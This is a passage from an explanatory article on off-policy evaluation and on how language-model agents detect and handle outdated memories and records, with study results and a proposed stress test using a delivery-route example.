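The weights can't detect a closed bridge, since they depend only on the two policies. The old policy's probabilities may also be hard to obtain. Counting the driver's turns gives an estimate, but it will be wrong if she relied on a traffic report that nobody logged. For a language model agent, an operator who has kept the old model and its full prompts could calculate the probabilities.

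### Estimating the current policy's value in context

Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's return from another policy's records. It can show that the recorded returns are out of date even if the roads and rewards haven't changed, as with last year's trips over the bridge.

Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, trained a network called InCOPE to make such estimates without changing its weights for each new problem. They generated many small decision problems, each with records from a behaviour policy and a second policy whose value they could calculate exactly. InCOPE learned to predict that value from the records and the second policy's action probabilities. For a new problem, its inputs include how often each action occurred in each state, the average rewards and the estimated transitions, and its output is a single value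 estimate. It estimates the behaviour policy's action probabilities from the records.

The table shows the average error for InCOPE and two of the six methods that Yu and colleagues compared it with. Each domain uses its own reward scale, so the errors are comparable only within a column. The number of recorded trajectories ranged from 4 to 160.

| Method | Grid navigation | Tumour treatment | Vehicle dispatch | Intensive care (semi-synthetic) |
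|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 1.519 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
| Model of the environment | 0.953 | 1.686 | 1.368 | 0.211 |
| InCOPE, trained on that domain | 0.765 | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0.065 |
| InCOPE, trained on all four | 0.766 | 0.510 | 0.449 | 0.087 |

The versions trained on a single domain had errors 19.7% to 67.1% below those of the best competing method. Yu and colleagues then kept the problem, the evaluated policy and the number of trajectories fixed while moving the behaviour policy further from the evaluated one. At the largest gap they tested, both versions of InCOPE had lower errors than every competitor in all four domains. In grid navigation and tumour treatment, their advantage became clearer as the policies diverged.

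However, InCOPE's error can be low even when the record contributes little. Retraining it without any information from the records raised its error in grid navigation only from 0.785 to 0.812, so most of its accuracy there came from similar problems seen in training. In vehicle dispatch, the error more than tripled. InCOPE outputs a value with no measure of confidence, so a user can't tell from the estimate alone how much the record contributed. It also covers only small problems with a countable set of states, and it assumes the records come from the task being evaluated.

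### Trying the decision without the record

The most direct test is to have the agent make the same decision with and without a record in its context, which is the comparison behind Run and Ding's measure of context validity. An operator can start by comparing only the agent's action probabilities. If they are the same, the record does no harm in that decision, so the operator doesn't need to run trials. If they differ, the operator has to compare outcomes to find out which context is better. Distinguishing a success rate of 60% from one of 40% takes about 95 runs in each condition, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The operator should also remove all the records from one version of the agent together, because the effect of removing one record can be hidden by similar records that remain.

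Removing a record also shortens the context, which might itself change the agent's performance. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by swapping one statement for another, which kept the contexts the same size. They gave language models four numbered statements and a question, with an instruction that later statements replace earlier ones. One context held the current answer and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated answer replaced one of the unrelated statements.

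Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly in the first context but only 44.6% in the second. Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 100% to 87.8%. All 50 new errors repeated the outdated answer, although the current one was still in the context. The swap shows that the outdated statement caused the errors, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the statement's age. The statements were artificial, and the outdated answer was often correct in the real world. For example, Pierre Beaumarchais did write *The Marriage of Figaro*. The models may therefore have repeated the outdated answers because they had learned them in training.

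### How well language model agents notice outdated facts

Language model agents could in principle spot an outdated record by reading it. In the STALE benchmark, Chao and colleagues found that models are much better at this when asked directly. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. The first figure in each pair is for conflicts about one fact, such as a user who lived in Seattle and has since set up utilities in Portland. The second is for knock-on effects, such as a broken leg that rules out cycling to work.

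| System | Asked whether the old fact still holds | Rejects a request that presumes it | Acts on the new fact unprompted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

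Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any model without an added memory system. When asked, it nearly always correctly said that a user had moved, yet it usually went along with a request that assumed otherwise. Retrieving the new evidence wasn't enough either. The memory system LightMem retrieved it in 77.5% of the cases with a false premise and still failed 99% of those.

CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, decides whether each old memory still holds when new information arrives, instead of leaving the conflict for the model to resolve later. This made it much better at rejecting false premises. But without prompting, it acted on the new information less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, perhaps partly because it runs on a weaker model.

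An agent may also fail because it checks the wrong memories. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six one-line memories, each linked to a source record, and let them inspect two sources before deciding. One memory prohibited one kind of discount. In some episodes a later record had withdrawn the prohibition, but the agent could learn this only by inspecting that source.

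Agents inspected the source of a remembered prohibition in 20.1% of episodes in the main run and 23.1% in a replication, less often than the 33% expected from choosing at random. When the prohibition no longer applied, 77.3% of decisions in the main run and 74.7% in the replication still followed it, as did 74.7% in a second scenario about choosing a supplier. In the main run, every agent that inspected the withdrawn prohibition's source then followed the correction, but agents were less likely to check a memory that read as settled. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the same memory, agents inspected its source in 66.9% and 72.9% of episodes.

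Redirecting one of the two checks to the right source raised the share of up-to-date decisions by 74.0, 72.7 and 61.3 percentage points in the three runs. It changed almost nothing when the prohibition was still valid. This intervention used knowledge that a real agent wouldn't have, but in a further test, simply telling agents to check memories that limit one of the available options raised up-to-date decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. Showing the date of each memory's latest source record didn't measurably help. The instruction may work less well elsewhere, because the outdated memory in this test limited the most tempting option.

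Filtering the memory before the agent reads it can prevent much of the harm. In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had agents cross an eight-by-eight grid of ice using one memory for each square, after some safe squares had become deadly holes and some holes had frozen over. The agents could also see the whole current grid as text. When the changes came in clusters, GPT-4o died in 74.4% of episodes with the unfiltered memories. The death rate fell to 31.6% when the model first compared the memories with the grid, ten at a time, and a filter removed those that conflicted with it. When the model checked all the memories at once, the rate fell only to 66.0%.

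With no memory, GPT-4o died in 28.0% of episodes. The grid already showed everything the agent needed, so the test measures the harm from old memories much better than the benefit of good ones. Perfect labels for the outdated entries gave no detectable improvement over the model's own filter. Some agents walked into a hole after the filter had correctly removed the memory that marked it as safe. When the agents saw the grid as an image, GPT-4o became far worse at finding the outdated entries, and filtering gave no consistent benefit.

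All these tests involve outdated facts, not outdated policies. In each one, the agent could find evidence against the outdated fact in the current grid, a later message or a source record. A model could therefore score perfectly on all of them and still turn into Market Street because last year's driver did.

### A stress test for outdated behaviour

A test of outdated policies needs records that still describe the environment accurately. An experimenter could run an old and a new policy in the same unchanged environment and put their trajectories together in one context. The total number of records should stay fixed at, say, eight, while the number of old ones varies from zero to eight. The task descriptions should match, so that the agent can't reject the old records just because they describe a different task.

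When the total number of records is fixed, adding old ones also removes new ones. To separate the effects of these two changes, the experimenter should repeat each mixture with unrelated text of equal length in place of the old records, following the swap by Poikarayil and colleagues. If performance dropped only with the old records, that would show they did harm beyond displacing new ones.

The test also needs a case in which the old records are worth keeping. Suppose the old driver always took the ring road and the new driver always takes the bridge and River Lane. Normally the new route takes 18 minutes and the old one takes 30. In the second case, the bridge is closed and the prompt contains a flood warning. A van that tries the bridge loses 20 minutes before it starts on the ring road. Only the old trips show the ring road as a route to the hospital. The table gives the average trip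 in minutes for four simple ways of using the eight records.

| How the agent uses the records | Bridge open, with 2 / 4 / 6 old trips | Bridge closed, with 2 / 4 / 6 old trips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies one at random | 21 / 24 / 27 | 45 / 40 / 35 |
| Discards the old ones | 18 / 18 / 18 | 50 / 50 / 50 |
| Always follows an old one | 30 / 30 / 30 | 30 / 30 / 30 |
| Follows the one that suits the conditions | 18 / 18 / 18 | 30 / 30 / 30 |

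If the bridge were always open, an agent that discards every old record would look perfect; its error shows only when the bridge is closed. For the same reason, an oracle-filtered control, in which the experimenter removes harmful records using information the agent lacks, should have two versions. One removes every old record, and the other removes a record only if it makes the present decision worse. When the bridge is closed, the two versions differ by 20 minutes, which is the time lost by treating old records as invalid. The agent's result should be compared with the second version, because no filter could do better.

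The experimenter should record what the agent recognises separately from what it does, because the two differed widely in Chao and colleagues' results. The experimenter could ask in one prompt which trips came from the earlier driver, in another for a route, and in a third for "the usual route" to see whether the agent accepts the premise. Further runs could add version labels to test whether the agent uses them.

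A single decision doesn't show whether an agent recovers. Run and Ding recommend reporting how quickly performance returns after a change and whether the agent reuses old context when earlier conditions come back. The van could make 20 trips in a row, with the bridge closing after the tenth and reopening after the fifteenth. Each trip would be added to the context, so the test would also show whether repeating the old route once early on leads the agent to repeat it again.

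Detecting a difference as small as ten points in a success rate near 50% takes about 390 runs per condition, far more than the 20 or fewer that some of the agent studies used. A simple text environment makes that many runs practical and lets the experimenter calculate the best route exactly. A failure there would be worth following up in a more realistic task, where each run takes more resources and the right answer is less certain.
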